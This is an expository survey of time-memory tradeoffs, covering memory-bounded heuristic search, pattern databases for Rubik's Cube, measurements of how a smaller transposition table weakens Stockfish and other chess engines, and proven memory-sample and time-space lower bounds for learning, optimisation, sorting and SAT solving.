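The overhead of IDA* stays low only if each pass is much larger than the last, which requires many states to share the same value of f. *Efficient memory-bounded search methods*, by Russell, considers the opposite extreme, in which every state has a different value and each new limit admits only one more state. Where A* examines k states, IDA* then examines 1 + 2 + … + k, or about k²/2. If A* examines a million states, IDA* examines about 500 billion. Problems with continuous costs, such as planning a tour of many cities or laying out a chip, come close to this. Russell produced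 the same effect in the 8-puzzle by adding a different tiny amount to each state's estimate. IDA* became drastically slower, while A* performed as before.

### Repeated states

Like the path-only program for the 8-puzzle, iterative deepening and IDA* search a state again whenever they reach it by another route. On an open square grid where each step goes up, down, left or right, only 841 cells lie within 20 steps of the start. Breadth-first search marks each cell when it first reaches it, so it finishes after 841 cells. A path-only search keeps no marks, so it follows all 4^20, or about 10^12, sequences of 20 steps and reaches each cell more than a billion times on average. At a billion steps per second, this takes 18 minutes, compared with less than a microsecond for breadth-first search, and saves only the memory for 841 marks. Within 40 steps there are 3,281 cells and about 10^24 sequences,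 which would take 38 million years to search.

If the program cannot reverse its previous step, 4.6 billion sequences of 20 steps remain, still more than five million per cell. If it must also finish its horizontal steps before taking a vertical one, exactly one sequence leads to each cell. This works only on an open grid, because with walls in the way the rule may exclude the only route. Such rules substitute knowledge of the problem for memory. On Rubik's Cube, for example, turning the front face and then the back face gives the same result as turning them in the opposite order. *Finding Optimal Solutions to Rubik's Cube Using Pattern Databases* (Korf, 1997) describes a program that allows only one of the two orders, which lowers the branching factor from 15 to 13.35.

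A heuristic reduces the number of repeats but doesn't eliminate them. Suppose the goal on the grid is ten cells to the right of the start and ten cells up, and the cells immediately to the left of the goal and below it are walls. In its first pass, IDA* with the Manhattan distance follows every direct route until it reaches a wall. It visits about 336,000 nodes, which cover only 118 different cells, before raising the limit.

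Korf describes the effect with two branching factors. The edge branching factor e is the number of moves available in a state, and the node branching factor b is the number of new states they lead to. Depth-first search to depth d takes time proportional to e^d and breadth-first search takes time proportional to b^d, so using depth-first search to save memory multiplies the time by about (e/b)^d. Doubling the depth squares this factor. In a chain where two different moves lead from each state to the next, e is 2 and b is 1, so there are about a billion paths after thirty steps. In the 15-puzzle e is only slightly larger than b, which is why IDA* could do without a record of visited states.

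### Between one path and everything

A program with some spare memory can store part of what it has searched, as chess programs do in transposition tables. Several search algorithms differ mainly in which part they store.

Recursive best-first search stores the current path and the alternatives at each step along it. Suppose the start has two successors, with f values of 10 and 12. The program searches below the first until every continuation there has a value above 12, say 14 or more. It then deletes that part of the tree, records the 14 and searches below the second successor. If the values there all come to exceed 14, it returns to the first successor and regenerates what it deleted. In *Linear-Space Best-First Search*, Korf reports that in his experiments this took only a constant factor more time than ordinary best-first search, with memory that grew in proportion to the depth. The factor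 is hard to predict for a new problem. *Recursive Best-First Search with Bounded Overhead* (Hatem, Kiesel and Ruml, 2015) reports that it depends on how widely the promising nodes are scattered over the tree, because the program must rebuild a branch each time it returns to it.

Russell's SMA* algorithm works like A* until memory is full. It then deletes the stored state with the highest f value to make room for a new one, and records that value at the deleted state's parent. If all the other options later turn out to be worse, it regenerates the deleted states. It finds an optimal solution if memory can hold the solution path.

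Russell tested SMA* on ten 8-puzzle positions with 20-move solutions, using the altered estimates that slow IDA* down. With more than 32% of the memory that A* used, SMA* always expanded the same number of nodes as A*, so A* must have been storing many states that it never needed again. With less memory, the number of nodes rose roughly as the memory to the power −1.33, so each halving of memory multiplied the nodes by about 2.5. SMA*'s bookkeeping also made each node take 1.5 to 3.5 times as much computation. Russell left out the effect of repeated states.

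Frontier search stores only the outermost states and deletes the interior. With each stored state, the program records which moves lead back inside, so that it does not search the interior again. On the open grid, it stores only the 80 cells at distance 20 instead of all 841. On a tree with a branching factor of 10, it saves very little memory, because the last level contains 90% of the nodes. The deleted interior includes the route to the goal. To recover the route, the program notes a state about halfway along it and then solves each half as a separate problem, dividing again as necessary. In a 2000 paper listed in the University of Alberta's *Reading list for CMPUT 651*, Korf and Zhang applied frontier search to sequence alignment, whose states form a grid of this kind.

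A program can even recognise repeats among states it never stores. Bryan (1996), in *Large Searches with Small Memory*, proposed a way to do this when counting the positions of Rubik's Cube at a given distance from the solved state. Suppose the program has stored every position up to n quarter turns away, but the next level, about nine times as large, doesn't fit in memory. The program generates each position on that level by adding a turn to a stored one. It then tries the twelve possible turns in a fixed order until one leads back to a stored position, and counts the new position only if that turn undoes the one it has just added. This way it counts each position once, however many routes lead there. The check takes about six turns on average. Going two levels beyond the stored positions takes about 57 tries per candidate, and Bryan, who hadn't tested the idea, thought three levels impractical.

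Disks hold more than main memory but respond slowly. In 1997 a disk needed about ten milliseconds per access, so a program that looked up states one at a time could handle 100 per second, while Korf's Rubik's Cube program handled 700,000 per second in main memory. Searches on disk therefore avoid looking up states one at a time. With delayed duplicate detection, which Korf described in 2003, the program writes new states to a file unchecked, sorts the file so that equal states are next to each other, and removes the repeats in one pass. A later breadth-first search by Korf, whose counts Holte reproduces, covered all 981 billion arrangements of the cube's twelve edge pieces. At two bits per arrangement, the record takes up 245 GB.

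### Tables computed in advance

Before the search starts, a program can also fill memory with a pattern database, a table of exact distances for a simplified version of the problem. It then uses those distances as a heuristic during the search. Culberson and Schaeffer introduced the method in 1996 for the 15-puzzle, and Korf applied it to Rubik's Cube a year later.

Korf's main table covers only the cube's eight corner pieces, which have 88,179,840 possible arrangements. A breadth-first search backwards from the solved cube finds the number of moves each arrangement needs. This number is never above eleven, so it fits into four bits. Solving the whole cube includes solving the corners, so the table never overestimates the moves remaining. Two more tables each cover six of the edge pieces and have 42,577,920 entries each. At each node, the program looks up all three values and uses the largest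 as its estimate. The tables occupy 82 MB and take an hour to compute. They are stored knowledge that is reused for every scrambled cube. The search itself, IDA*, needs little working memory beyond the current path.

The program solved ten randomly scrambled cubes, one in 16 moves, three in 17 and six in 18. As far as Korf could determine, these were the first optimal solutions of random cubes. The search generated 3.7 billion nodes for the easiest cube and 1.02 trillion for the hardest, which took about 17 days. Repeating the shallower passes added 8% to the time, which matches the ratio b/(b − 1) for a branching factor b of 13.35. Korf estimated that finding an 18-move solution would take over 250 years with a version of the Manhattan distance instead of the tables. A complete search to that depth with the tables takes less than four weeks, so 82 MB of stored distances cut the time by a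 factor of more than 3,000.

Korf conjectured that search time is about n/m, where n is the number of states in the problem and m is the number of entries in the tables. If each state leads to about b new ones, d moves lead to about b^d states, so a typical solution is about log_b n moves long and the typical distance in a table is about log_b m. If the heuristic lets the program stop log_b m moves early, the time is b^(log_b n − log_b m), which equals n/m. For the cube, n/m is 250 billion, and the program averaged 353 billion nodes.

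The close agreement depends on two errors that partly cancel. Different sequences of moves reach the same arrangement, so the distances in the tables are longer than log m and the heuristic is better than the rule implies. But IDA* cuts off states with high estimates and mostly searches states with low ones, so the heuristic reduces the search less than its average value suggests.

Holte and Hernádvölgyi (1999), in *A Space-Time Tradeoff for Memory-Based Heuristics*, tested the conjecture on a large scale and confirmed a direct relationship between table size and search time. In a further test, *Experiments with Automatically Created Memory-Based Heuristics*, they automatically generated thousands of tables, which for the 8-puzzle ranged from 252 to 30,240 entries. As the tables grew, the number of expanded states fell along a nearly straight line on logarithmic scales, but doubling a table's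 size reduced that number by less than half. These searches used A*, which already avoids much repeated work by storing states, so a small table was less of a handicap than it would be for IDA*.

IDA* on Rubik's Cube comes closer to Korf's rule. Holte reports figures for 1,000 cubes, searched to a depth of 12 with four different tables. The largest table had 35 times as many entries as the smallest and reduced the number of nodes expanded by a factor of 31. Korf had by then refined the rule by dividing m by 1 + log m. With this correction, the product of memory and time varied by only about 13% across the four tables.

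If the rule holds, a table of fixed size helps less as problems get larger. Adding a row of tiles to a puzzle multiplies n, and with m fixed, the time rises by the same factor. Increasing memory and time together works much better, since a table of √n entries leaves a search of about √n nodes. For the cube, √n is 6.6 billion. That many entries fit into 3.3 GB, and searching that many nodes would take less than three hours at the speed of Korf's 1997 program. But √n also grows exponentially with the size of the puzzle. In Holte's view, storing the tables on disk or across many computers provides a large constant-factor gain but does not change this growth.

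The content of a table also matters. Holte describes a table of 1,310,720 entries for a block-stacking problem, of which the search could use only 89,400. In other experiments, compressing a table to a ninth of its size made the search only 2.25 times as long. The saving can be larger still when a problem splits into similar parts, because the program can look up each part in the same small table and add the results. This method was tested on a puzzle in which the player sorts a stack of pancakes by flipping the top of the stack. Going from 20 to 40 pancakes multiplied the number of nodes by only 120, although the number of states rose from 20! to 40!, a factor of more than 10^29.

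### What decides the exchange rate

How much extra time a search needs to save memory depends mainly on how often different paths reach the same state. Korf counted 2.5 × 10^20 sequences of 18 moves on Rubik's Cube, which has 4.3 × 10^19 positions. A brute-force search that keeps only its current path would therefore visit each position about six times. Storing every position at half a byte each would take about 20 billion gigabytes, so a sixfold increase in time is a very good trade. On the open grid, the same method saves about a hundred bytes and takes more than a billion times as long.

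The quality of the heuristic determines how many states a program has to search, and so how many it could repeat. A perfect heuristic would lead A* and IDA* straight to the goal, making a record of visited states useless. Even a moderate improvement can remove the need to trade extra time for memory, as switching from misplaced tiles to Manhattan distance did for A* in the Duluth measurements. A weak heuristic leaves far more states to search, and if many paths lead to each of them, a program without room to store them may repeat most of its work.

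## How much strength does a chess program lose when its memory is cut?

Chess programs provide unusually careful measurements of how much a search loses with less memory. Their basic search stores only the current line of play, as iterative deepening does, and most of the remaining memory holds a table of positions already searched. The user sets the table's size, so a tester can shrink it, change nothing else, and have the program play thousands of games against itself.

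### Alpha-beta search

A chess program judges a move by examining the opponent's replies, its own answers to those, and so on to some depth, where it estimates how good each position is. It assumes that each side chooses its best move. If every position has 30 legal moves, a search of eight half-moves (four by each player) ends in 30^8, or about 656 billion, positions. According to the guide by the developers of Stockfish, a free program far stronger than any human player, this plain method is practical only to a depth of eight to ten half-moves.

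Alpha-beta search gets the same answer with less work by skipping moves that cannot affect the result. Suppose the program has found that its first move is worth 3 points, then finds a reply to its second move that leaves it with only 1. The opponent can always choose that reply, so the second move is worth at most 1 point, and the program can reject it without examining the other replies. If the program always tries the best move first, it needs to examine only about 2 × 30^4, or 1.6 million, of the 656 billion final positions, but it must examine all of them if it always tries the worst move first.

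Like other depth-first searches, alpha-beta leaves most of the memory free. Dennis Breuker's thesis, *Memory versus search in games*, examines how to use that memory. According to its *Thesis summary*, one use is to avoid re-searching transpositions, identical positions that occur in different parts of the tree.

### What the table stores

*Transposition Tables* (2026) lists six fields in a typical entry: the best move found, the value from the search, a quick estimate made before the search, the depth of the search, the entry's age and a 16-bit check number. The entry takes ten bytes, so 1 MB holds about 100,000 positions. To find an entry, the program computes a 64-bit number from the position and uses part of it to choose a slot. The check number comes from the same 64 bits and shows whether the entry in that slot belongs to this position.

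When the search reaches a stored position, the program can use the stored value if the earlier search was at least as deep as the one it now needs and the value is precise enough. Alpha-beta often finds only a lower or upper bound on a position's value, which helps only if it is enough to reject a move. An entry from a shallower search still supplies a good move to try first, so each pass of iterative deepening improves the move order of the next.

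A large search produces more positions than the table has slots, so the program needs a rule for which entries to keep. Breuker, Uiterwijk and van den Herik (1994) compared seven such rules on middle-game positions. The best used a two-level table and gave priority to entries with the most positions searched below them, since those results would take longest to recompute.

If a position comes up again after the program has overwritten its entry, the program has to search it again, and without the stored move it may try the moves in a worse order. This takes extra time, which in a timed game means a shallower search, but it does not make the program's later calculations wrong.

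### The Stockfish measurements

Testers measure the loss of strength in Elo points. A lead of 100 points predicts a score of about 64%, with a draw counting as half a point. The Stockfish project tested version 15.1 with different table sizes in games of 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move, and in games four times as long. The rows below pair results with the same ratio of table size to thinking time.

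| Table, 60 s + 0.6 s | Elo change | Table, 240 s + 2.4 s | Elo change |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 64 MB | 0 | 256 MB | 0 |
| 32 MB | −3.8 | 128 MB | −1.0 |
| 16 MB | +0.7 | 64 MB | −0.8 |
| 8 MB | −10.7 | 32 MB | −12.1 |
| 4 MB | −21.5 | 16 MB | −21.4 |
| 2 MB | −29.5 | 8 MB | −32.3 |
| 1 MB | −47.8 | 4 MB | −52.4 |
| | | 2 MB | −67.4 |
| | | 1 MB | −95.2 |

In the shorter games, cutting the table from 64 MB to 1 MB lowered the program's rating by 47.8 Elo, with an error of 8.8. The program with 1 MB would score about 43% against the one with 64 MB. In the longer games, the program played as well with 64 MB as with 256 MB, within the error, but cutting the table to 1 MB lowered its rating by 95.2 Elo, with an error of 6.6, which corresponds to a score of about 37%.

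The losses in each row are nearly equal, differing by less than five points, with errors of about 4 to 13. Over this range, the loss depends on the size of the table relative to the thinking time, so a program that thinks four times as long needs a table about four times as large to avoid losing more strength. The official guide uses the same proportion, recommending 64 MB for the 60-second games, 192 MB for games three times as long, and 512 MB for the 60-second games with eight processor threads. It also advises keeping the table less than 30% full on average.

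A 1 MB table had room for about a seventh of the positions the program would otherwise have stored in the shorter games, and only about 3% in the longer games. In the shorter games, the 64 MB table was 11% full on average, which is about 700,000 positions at ten bytes per entry. In the longer games, the 256 MB table held about 3.5 million positions.

A 2024 test of Stockfish accidentally measured the effect of memory with several threads. The old version played with 64 MB by mistake, and the new one with 512 MB. Blass, in *size of hash tables engines need at bullet time control*, quotes the developers' explanation that this was why removing a piece of code had seemed to improve the program by 12 Elo, with an error of 3.7. The games used seven threads and 70 seconds plus 0.7 per move, for which the guide's proportion gives about 520 MB. The eightfold cut therefore lowered the program's strength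 by about 12 Elo, compared with 10.7 for the eightfold cut in the 60-second games.

### How much extra time makes up for the loss

To express these losses as an equivalent loss of time, we need to know how much Elo a program gains from extra time. In an older test by the Stockfish project, a program given eight times as long to think gained 217.9 Elo, or about 73 per doubling. A later series varied Stockfish 14's time against Stockfish 17, which had 60 seconds plus 0.6 per move. Quadrupling Stockfish 14's time from the base reduced its deficit from 164 to 88 Elo, a gain of 38 per doubling. The next doubling gained 42.

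If doubling the thinking time adds g Elo, a program needs 2^(L/g) times as long to make up for a loss of L Elo. To recover the 47.8 Elo lost in the shorter games, it would need 1.6 times as long if g is 73 and 2.4 times as long if g is 38. The 64-fold cut in memory therefore weakens the program about as much as losing a third to three-fifths of its thinking time. Since 16 MB did as well as 64 MB, a 16-fold cut from 16 MB would cause the same loss.

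In the longer games, recovering the lost 95.2 Elo would take 2.5 to 5.7 times as much thinking time. This multiple is higher than in the shorter games because a longer search produces more results and the small table holds a smaller share of them. A program with little memory also gains less from extra time. With ample memory, four times the thinking time gains about 145 Elo at the older rate, or 76 in the Stockfish 14 games. With the table fixed at 1 MB, the program's deficit grows from 47.8 to 95.2 Elo with the same increase in time, so it gains 47.4 Elo less, losing between a third and three-fifths of the benefit.

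At 16 MB, the same calculation gives a loss of 15% to 29% of the benefit. The loss cannot reach 100%, because alpha-beta search goes deeper with more time even without a table. But a forecast based on programs with large tables would overestimate how much a program with a small, fixed table can gain from more time.

These rates are rough because they combine results from different experiments. The memory test used Stockfish 15.1, while the gains from extra time were measured on other versions. The choice of openings also matters, because strong programs draw most games from balanced positions, which shrinks Elo differences. The memory test used openings that favour one side, as did the Stockfish 14 games behind the figures of 38 and 42. With more balanced openings, Stockfish 14 gained only about 26 Elo per doubling of time between one and four times the base time. The older test used yet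 another set of openings. Stockfish has since reached version 18, and a small table may affect it differently.

### Direct tests of time against memory

The clearest test would be to give a program with a small table more time until it played as well as a copy with a large one. No such match appears to be on record, but chess programmers have measured how long a program takes to reach a given depth, which is a similar test.

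In *Effect of the Hash Table size*, Laskos ran Houdini 4, another strong program, to depth 21 on 100 positions. This took 32 minutes 32 seconds with a 256 MB hash table and 53 minutes 2 seconds with a 4 MB one. The 64-fold cut multiplied the time by 1.63, or by about 1.085 for each halving, which is at the low end of the range derived from Stockfish's games. Laskos estimated that these searches could use well over 1 GB, so even the 256 MB table was too small, and a comparison with a large enough table would probably show a bigger difference.

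H. G. Muller, who writes chess programs, measured an even smaller effect. Search time began to rise only when the table had fewer than a tenth as many entries as the tree had positions. Below that point, with his best rule for overwriting entries, speed grew as the twelfth root of the table's size, so a 4,096-fold cut doubled the time. A 64-fold cut would multiply it by 1.4.

In *size of hash almost change nothing for berserk13*, Blass reported playing the program Berserk with a 2 MB hash table against the same program with a 256 MB table, at a million positions per move. The version with the smaller table won 37–35. Muller replied that games are an inefficient way to measure such small effects. He estimated that detecting a 1% change in speed takes about 80,000 games, while timing the search on a few hundred positions takes no longer than playing one or two games. Blass objected that measuring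 the time to reach a fixed depth misses part of a table's value, because a stored result may come from a deeper search than the program currently needs and so extend the search beyond its nominal depth. Muller thought this was rare in the middle game but common in endgames with few pieces or blocked pawns.

Blass's objection may partly explain why Stockfish's games imply that making up for lost memory takes more extra time than the timings suggest. At Laskos's rate, Stockfish would need 1.9 times as much time to make up for the 256-fold memory cut in the longer games, but the games imply 2.5 to 5.7 times as much. Houdini and Stockfish prune their search trees differently, which could also account for the gap.

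The loss also grows with thinking time in Komodo Dragon, a program from a different team. fastgm's *Hash experiment* tested version 2.5.1 with six table sizes. At two minutes plus one second per move, the program was 4 to 6 Elo weaker with 16 MB than with the larger tables, and its strength was practically equal at sizes from 128 MB to 2 GB. At four minutes plus two seconds per move, the deficit with 16 MB grew to 9 to 15 Elo. About 70% of these games ended in draws, so the figures are not directly comparable with Stockfish's.

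A larger table can slow the program slightly. In *Effect of Hahtable size*, a discussion started by Patishi, Muller explains that very large tables overflow the processor's record of where memory pages are. The processor then needs an extra memory access before it can fetch an entry. This may offset part of the benefit of the next few doublings in table size.

### Programs that store their search tree

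Unlike alpha-beta, some game programs use a stored tree to decide what to search next, so their memory use grows with time.

Leela Chess Zero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which stores its search tree in memory. The program starts at the current position and moves down the tree, favouring moves that have scored well or that it has rarely tried. At the edge of the tree it adds a position, evaluates it, and updates the averages of all positions along the path, then repeats the process. If a program adds 100,000 positions per second and each takes 100 bytes, it fills 16 GB in 27 minutes. After that, it has to stop adding positions or delete part of the tree. If a neural network supplies the evaluations, re-evaluating a position at the edge of the tree usually gives the same number, so searching longer without adding positions helps little.

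Proof-number search tries to establish whether a position is a forced win. For every position in the tree, it stores the smallest number of unresolved positions it must still settle to prove the win, and the corresponding number to disprove it. It always works on the part of the tree where a proof or disproof looks closest. *Proof-Number Search and its Variants* explains that the method must store the whole tree and stop early when memory is full. After that, extra time doesn't help unless the algorithm changes.

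One remedy, called PN², runs a second proof-number search at each leaf of the first tree. Once the second search has improved the estimate for its leaf, the program can delete most of that search and reuse the space. With room for a million positions at each level, it could examine up to 10^12 positions while storing only two million at a time. The drawback is repeated work, because a later search may need positions that the program has deleted.

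Another variant of proof-number search, PDS, searches depth-first, so it does not need to store the whole tree. *PDS-PN*, by Winands, Uiterwijk and van den Herik, compares the original method, PN², PDS and alpha-beta on endgames of the board game Lines of Action. PN² and PDS did best on the hard problems. The paper's own method combines the two, with PDS on the first level and ordinary proof-number search on the second. A program that stores its tree can therefore be adapted to a smaller memory, but its search method has to change, while an alpha-beta program needs only a smaller table.

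### Endgame tables

Chess programs can also use endgame tables, which store the correct result for every position with up to a certain number of pieces. The Stockfish project measured the gain from tables for up to six pieces, held in main memory, at a time control of 10 seconds plus 0.1 seconds per move. Versions 6 to 11 gained 14 to 17 Elo, but version 15 gained only 2.7, with an error of 1.4. The Chessprogramming wiki also notes that the gain fell after Stockfish began to evaluate positions with a neural network. With the network, Stockfish presumably plays most of these endgames well enough without the tables.

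Extra thinking time makes endgame tables less valuable because the program can work out more of the answers itself. For a development version of Stockfish 10, six-piece tables were worth about 20 Elo with 10 seconds per game plus 0.1 seconds per move, and 10.6 Elo with six times as long. A transposition table, which is the program's working memory, becomes more valuable with time because a longer search produces more results worth keeping. The measured value of endgame tables is therefore a poor guide to the value of working memory.

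### Why chess may understate the value of memory

A chess program loses little strength with a small table for several reasons. With many pieces on the board, two different lines of play seldom lead to exactly the same position, so most stored results are never needed again. Alpha-beta also reduces the work needed to recompute a lost result. According to the official guide, Stockfish 15.1 considers only about 1.5 moves per half-move on average in a search to depth 50, although most positions have 20 to 40 legal moves. Most positions in such a tree have few others below them, and a good replacement rule can discard their results first.

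A chess program can recompute everything in its table of search results from data that stays in memory, because the position on the board takes up only a few dozen bytes and the rules do not change. In the Stockfish tests, only this table shrank, and the evaluation network stayed in memory too. A system that has to discard its observations or the only copy of an earlier conclusion may not be able to recover them by running longer.

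Frequent draws can also hide a difference in strength. fastgm's *AlphaZero Chess test* reports a 100-game match, played at one minute per move with 31 threads, in which Stockfish 8 with 16 GB of memory beat the same program with 512 MB by 51 to 49, with 96 games drawn. The result is compatible with no effect or a modest one. A problem that has to be solved completely would show the difference more clearly, because there is no equivalent of a draw for a program that runs out of time.

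## When does extra time fail to make up for missing memory?

A chess program can recompute results it discards, but extra time cannot restore information that a system read once and did not store. Suppose a system reads 1,000 arbitrary bits once, and a user may then ask for any one of them. With 999 bits of memory, the system has at most 2^999 configurations for 2^1,000 possible strings, so at least two strings leave it in the same configuration. If the user asks for a bit where those two strings differ, the system gives the same answer for both and is wrong for one of them. More computation does not help, because both runs start from the same configuration and receive the same question.

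The argument applies only to systems that must always be right. A system that only has to be right most of the time can use less memory. If it stores the first 900 bits of a random string and guesses the other 100, it answers 95% of questions about single bits correctly. But with 900 bits of memory, it can reproduce only one whole string in 2^100. The argument also assumes that every string is possible. A short program can generate a million digits of pi, so a system can discard the digits and use extra time to regenerate them.

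The limit disappears if the system can reread the source. It then needs only about ten bits to remember which bit the user wants and ten more to keep track of its position as it reads. Without rereading, the limit applies to any system, so it also restricts the length of text that a language model with a fixed-size state can copy.

### Learning from examples seen once

A learner usually has to find the rule behind its examples, and the rule may be much shorter than the examples. In parity learning, the rule is a hidden string of n bits. Each example consists of a random set of positions and whether the hidden string has an odd or even number of ones there. The learner sees each example only once but can always get a new one.

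Every example is a linear equation in the hidden bits, so the learner can solve for them by Gaussian elimination, which combines equations to remove one variable at a time. According to *Time-Space Tradeoffs for Learning from Small Test Spaces* (2017), this takes about n + 1 examples and (n + 1)² bits of memory for n hidden bits. With 100 hidden bits, that is 101 examples and 10,201 bits of memory. Alternatively, the learner can test up to 2^100 candidate strings one at a time against new examples, storing only the current candidate.

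*Fast Learning Requires Good Memory* (Raz, 2016) describes two ways to save memory that fall between these extremes. After k steps of elimination, the learner can keep its equations in a form where the first k columns follow a fixed pattern and don't need to be stored. This leaves k × (n − k) coefficients, at most n²/4. The learner can also wait for examples that leave out certain variables, solve the smaller problem first and add the missing variables later. Leaving out j variables makes usable examples 2^j times rarer. For 100 variables, the approximate requirements are as follows, not counting the space for the example being read.

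| Method | Memory | Examples | Time at a billion examples per second |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Elimination on all variables | 2,550 bits | 200 | less than a microsecond |
| Elimination, 25 variables left out at first | 1,440 bits | 5 × 10^9 | 5 seconds |
| Elimination, 60 variables left out at first | 420 bits | 9 × 10^19 | 2,900 years |
| Guessing | 110 bits | 10^30 | 4 × 10^13 years |

Raz proved that no learner with fewer than n²/25 bits of memory can avoid an increase of this kind. Such a learner needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with n, even with unlimited computation between examples. For 100 variables, n²/25 is 400 bits. The theorem doesn't specify the rate of exponential growth, so it gives no minimum number of examples for that case. The table shows only what known methods need.

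The first part of the proof covers learners that store only equations. To find all 100 bits, such a learner must at some point hold twenty independent equations. It gets closer to a memory state with a particular set of twenty only when a new example, combined with equations it already has, produces an equation in that set. At most 2^40 of the 2^100 possible examples do this, so the chance is at most 2^−60 each time, and it has to happen twenty times. Even with a million examples, the chance of ever reaching that state is below 2^−800. A learner with much less than 800 bits of memory has far fewer than 2^800 states, so it will almost certainly never reach any state with twenty equations. For general n, the exponent grows with n², so the learner needs memory quadratic in n.

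A learner could also store something other than equations. Raz shows that an equation-storing learner can closely imitate any other learner if it has enough additional states. The imitation multiplies the number of states by 2 to a power proportional to n², and the proof still works with this increase only if the original memory is a small enough multiple of n².

Raz's theorem holds for typical cases, because both the hidden string and the examples are random. It also applies to learners that succeed only occasionally, since a learner with too little memory and too few examples has an exponentially small chance of finding the string. However, the amounts of memory involved are small by modern standards. A laptop with 16 GB could run the compact form of elimination on about 700,000 variables.

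Rereading the same examples helps only if the learner can do it many times. *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (2023) cites a result by Garg, Raz and Tal for two passes over the examples: with much less than n^1.5 bits of memory, the learner needs a number of examples exponential in √n. The paper proves tight bounds for any constant number of passes. These limits no longer hold when the number of passes is proportional to n. A method for solving linear equations that Douglas Wiedemann published in 1986 makes a small multiple of n passes over a stored list and needs memory only roughly proportional to n.

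### When the answer can improve gradually

Parity learning is unusually hard with little memory because a nearly correct guess fits the data no better than a bad one. A guess with one wrong bit agrees with half of all examples on average, as does a guess with fifty wrong bits. In most practical learning problems, a better guess fits the data better, so a learner can improve a single stored guess step by step.

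Linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of d inputs to data, is the continuous counterpart of parity learning. In *Memory-Sample Tradeoffs for Linear Regression with Small Error*, Sharan, Sidford and Valiant (2019) proved that a learner with at most d²/4 bits of memory needs a number of examples at least proportional to d × log log(1/ε) to get within a small error ε. With memory proportional to d² × log(1/ε), d examples are enough. Even for an error of 2^−1,024, log log(1/ε) is only 10, so the proved increase in examples is at most about tenfold, up to a constant factor. The result also assumes almost noiseless data, with noise of at most 2^(−d/5) according to *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (2023), or about 10^−60 for 1,000 inputs.

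Convex optimisation means finding the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. The program can query any point to learn the function's value and slope there. It can repeat a query to recover information it has discarded, but each query takes time. Gradient descent stores only its current point and moves downhill. Cutting-plane methods also store earlier slopes, each of which rules out part of the space. Ignoring constant factors, with 1,000 variables and a permitted error of 0.001, gradient descent needs on the order of a million queries and 10,000 bits of memory, while the best cutting-plane methods need about 10,000 queries and 10 million bits. Cutting memory by a factor of 1,000 therefore requires about 100 times as many queries.

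*Efficient Convex Optimization Requires Superlinear Memory* (Valiant, 2022) proved that, on problems with d variables, programs with well under d^1.25 bits of memory must make extra queries. *Memory-Query Tradeoffs for Randomized Convex Optimization* (2023) showed that reaching the minimum number of queries takes memory of order d², even for programs that make random choices. That proof covered only extremely small errors, and *Stronger Memory-Query Tradeoffs for Convex Optimization* (Menart, Nikolov and Shamir, 2026) extended it to errors as large as one over a power of d. It also showed that for deterministic programs, when memory falls from slightly above d² bits to slightly below, the number of queries rises from about d to at least about d^(4/3), ignoring logarithms, which is a tenfold increase for 1,000 variables.

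These bounds on convex optimisation concern worst cases. The proofs use a function with a barrier that depends on a large random matrix. A program that cannot store the matrix must use many queries to learn about it again each time it makes progress. Ordinary functions need not contain such a barrier, and Menart and colleagues note that gradient descent remains the dominant method in practice. Cutting-plane methods also need at least about d³ operations to choose their queries, so they are not always faster than gradient descent, even though they use more memory and fewer queries.

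### Sorting a list that stays available

When the whole input stays readable, a program can always reread it, but the number of readings it needs may grow as memory shrinks. Beame (1991), in *A General Sequential Time-Space Tradeoff for Finding Unique Elements*, studied programs that output the numbers that occur exactly once in a list. His algorithm uses one small counter for each possible value to record whether it has occurred never, once or more than once. If memory is too small for all the counters, the program reads the list once for each range of values, outputs the unique numbers in that range and reuses the counters for the next.

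A program that reads a billion numbers between one and a billion needs 250 MB to keep a two-bit counter for each possible value. With that much memory it needs only one pass, which takes a second at a billion numbers per second. With 1 MB it needs 250 passes, or about four minutes, and with 1 kB it needs 250,000 passes, or almost three days. Time T multiplied by space S remains of order n², where n is the count of numbers, so halving the memory doubles the time.

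Beame proved that no program can do better than this by more than a constant factor. He divides the run into stretches in which the program reads at most a quarter of the list. During a stretch, any unread number might duplicate one the program reports as unique. If the program remembers nothing from earlier stretches, the chance that m such reports are all correct is at most e^(−m/2). S bits of memory can be in at most 2^S states, so remembering earlier stretches raises this chance by at most a factor of 2^S. A stretch can therefore reliably produce only about 1.4 correct reports per bit of memory. On a random list, more than a third of the numbers are unique on average, so the program needs many stretches. By the proof's constants, a program with 1 kB of memory needs at least about 2,000 passes over the billion numbers, compared with 250,000 for the algorithm.

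The same bound applies to sorting, since equal numbers are adjacent in a sorted list and the unique ones are then easy to pick out. Borodin and Cook had proved a slightly weaker bound of n²/log n in *A Time-Space Tradeoff for Sorting on a General Sequential Model of Computation* (1982). The algorithm in *Optimal Time-Space Trade-Offs for Sorting* achieves a time-space product of n² for every amount of space from log n to n/log n. Beame's bound also holds on average over random lists, but it assumes that the program cannot write over its input. Borodin and Cook point out that their method doesn't apply to sorting in place, where the list itself serves as working memory.

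### Yes-or-no problems and SAT solvers

Beame's proof relies on the large number of outputs. For problems with a single yes-or-no answer, the proved minimum times are much lower. Raz cites examples where a program with less than about n bits of memory needs at least n × √(log n/log log n) time, up to a constant. For an input of a billion bits, the square root is about 2.5. Nobody has proved that any such problem with a fast algorithm needs even quadratic time when memory is as small as log n. Researchers suspect that many of these problems need much more time than has been proved, but they base this on the failure to find better algorithms.

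One example is SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. *Width-parameterized SAT* (2011) compares two algorithms on formulas with a given treewidth, a measure of how tangled the connections between the variables are. For a formula of length 1,000 with treewidth 20, the first takes about 10^12 steps and a million units of memory, ignoring smaller factors. The second needs only modest memory but takes about 10^95 steps. The paper conjectures that no algorithm can be as fast as the first while using as little memory as the second.

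Researchers can prove more if they restrict the way a program reasons. Most successful SAT solvers search by trying values and backing up from contradictions. At each contradiction, the solver works out a reason and stores it as a new clause, a statement that at least one of several conditions holds. Clause learning keeps the solver from repeating the mistake elsewhere. Nordström (2013), in *Pebble Games, Proof Complexity, and Time-Space Trade-offs*, calls memory the main bottleneck after exponential worst-case running time, because solvers cannot store every clause they learn.

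When a solver of this kind finds that a formula has no solution, its run amounts to a proof in a system called resolution. Resolution has one rule, which combines two clauses and removes a variable on which they disagree. For example, "x or y" and "x or not y" give "x". If other clauses give "not x", the two results contradict each other and the proof is complete. The length of a proof is its number of clauses, and its space is the largest number of clauses that have to be in memory at once. Discarding a clause saves space, but the solver has to derive it again if the proof needs it later.

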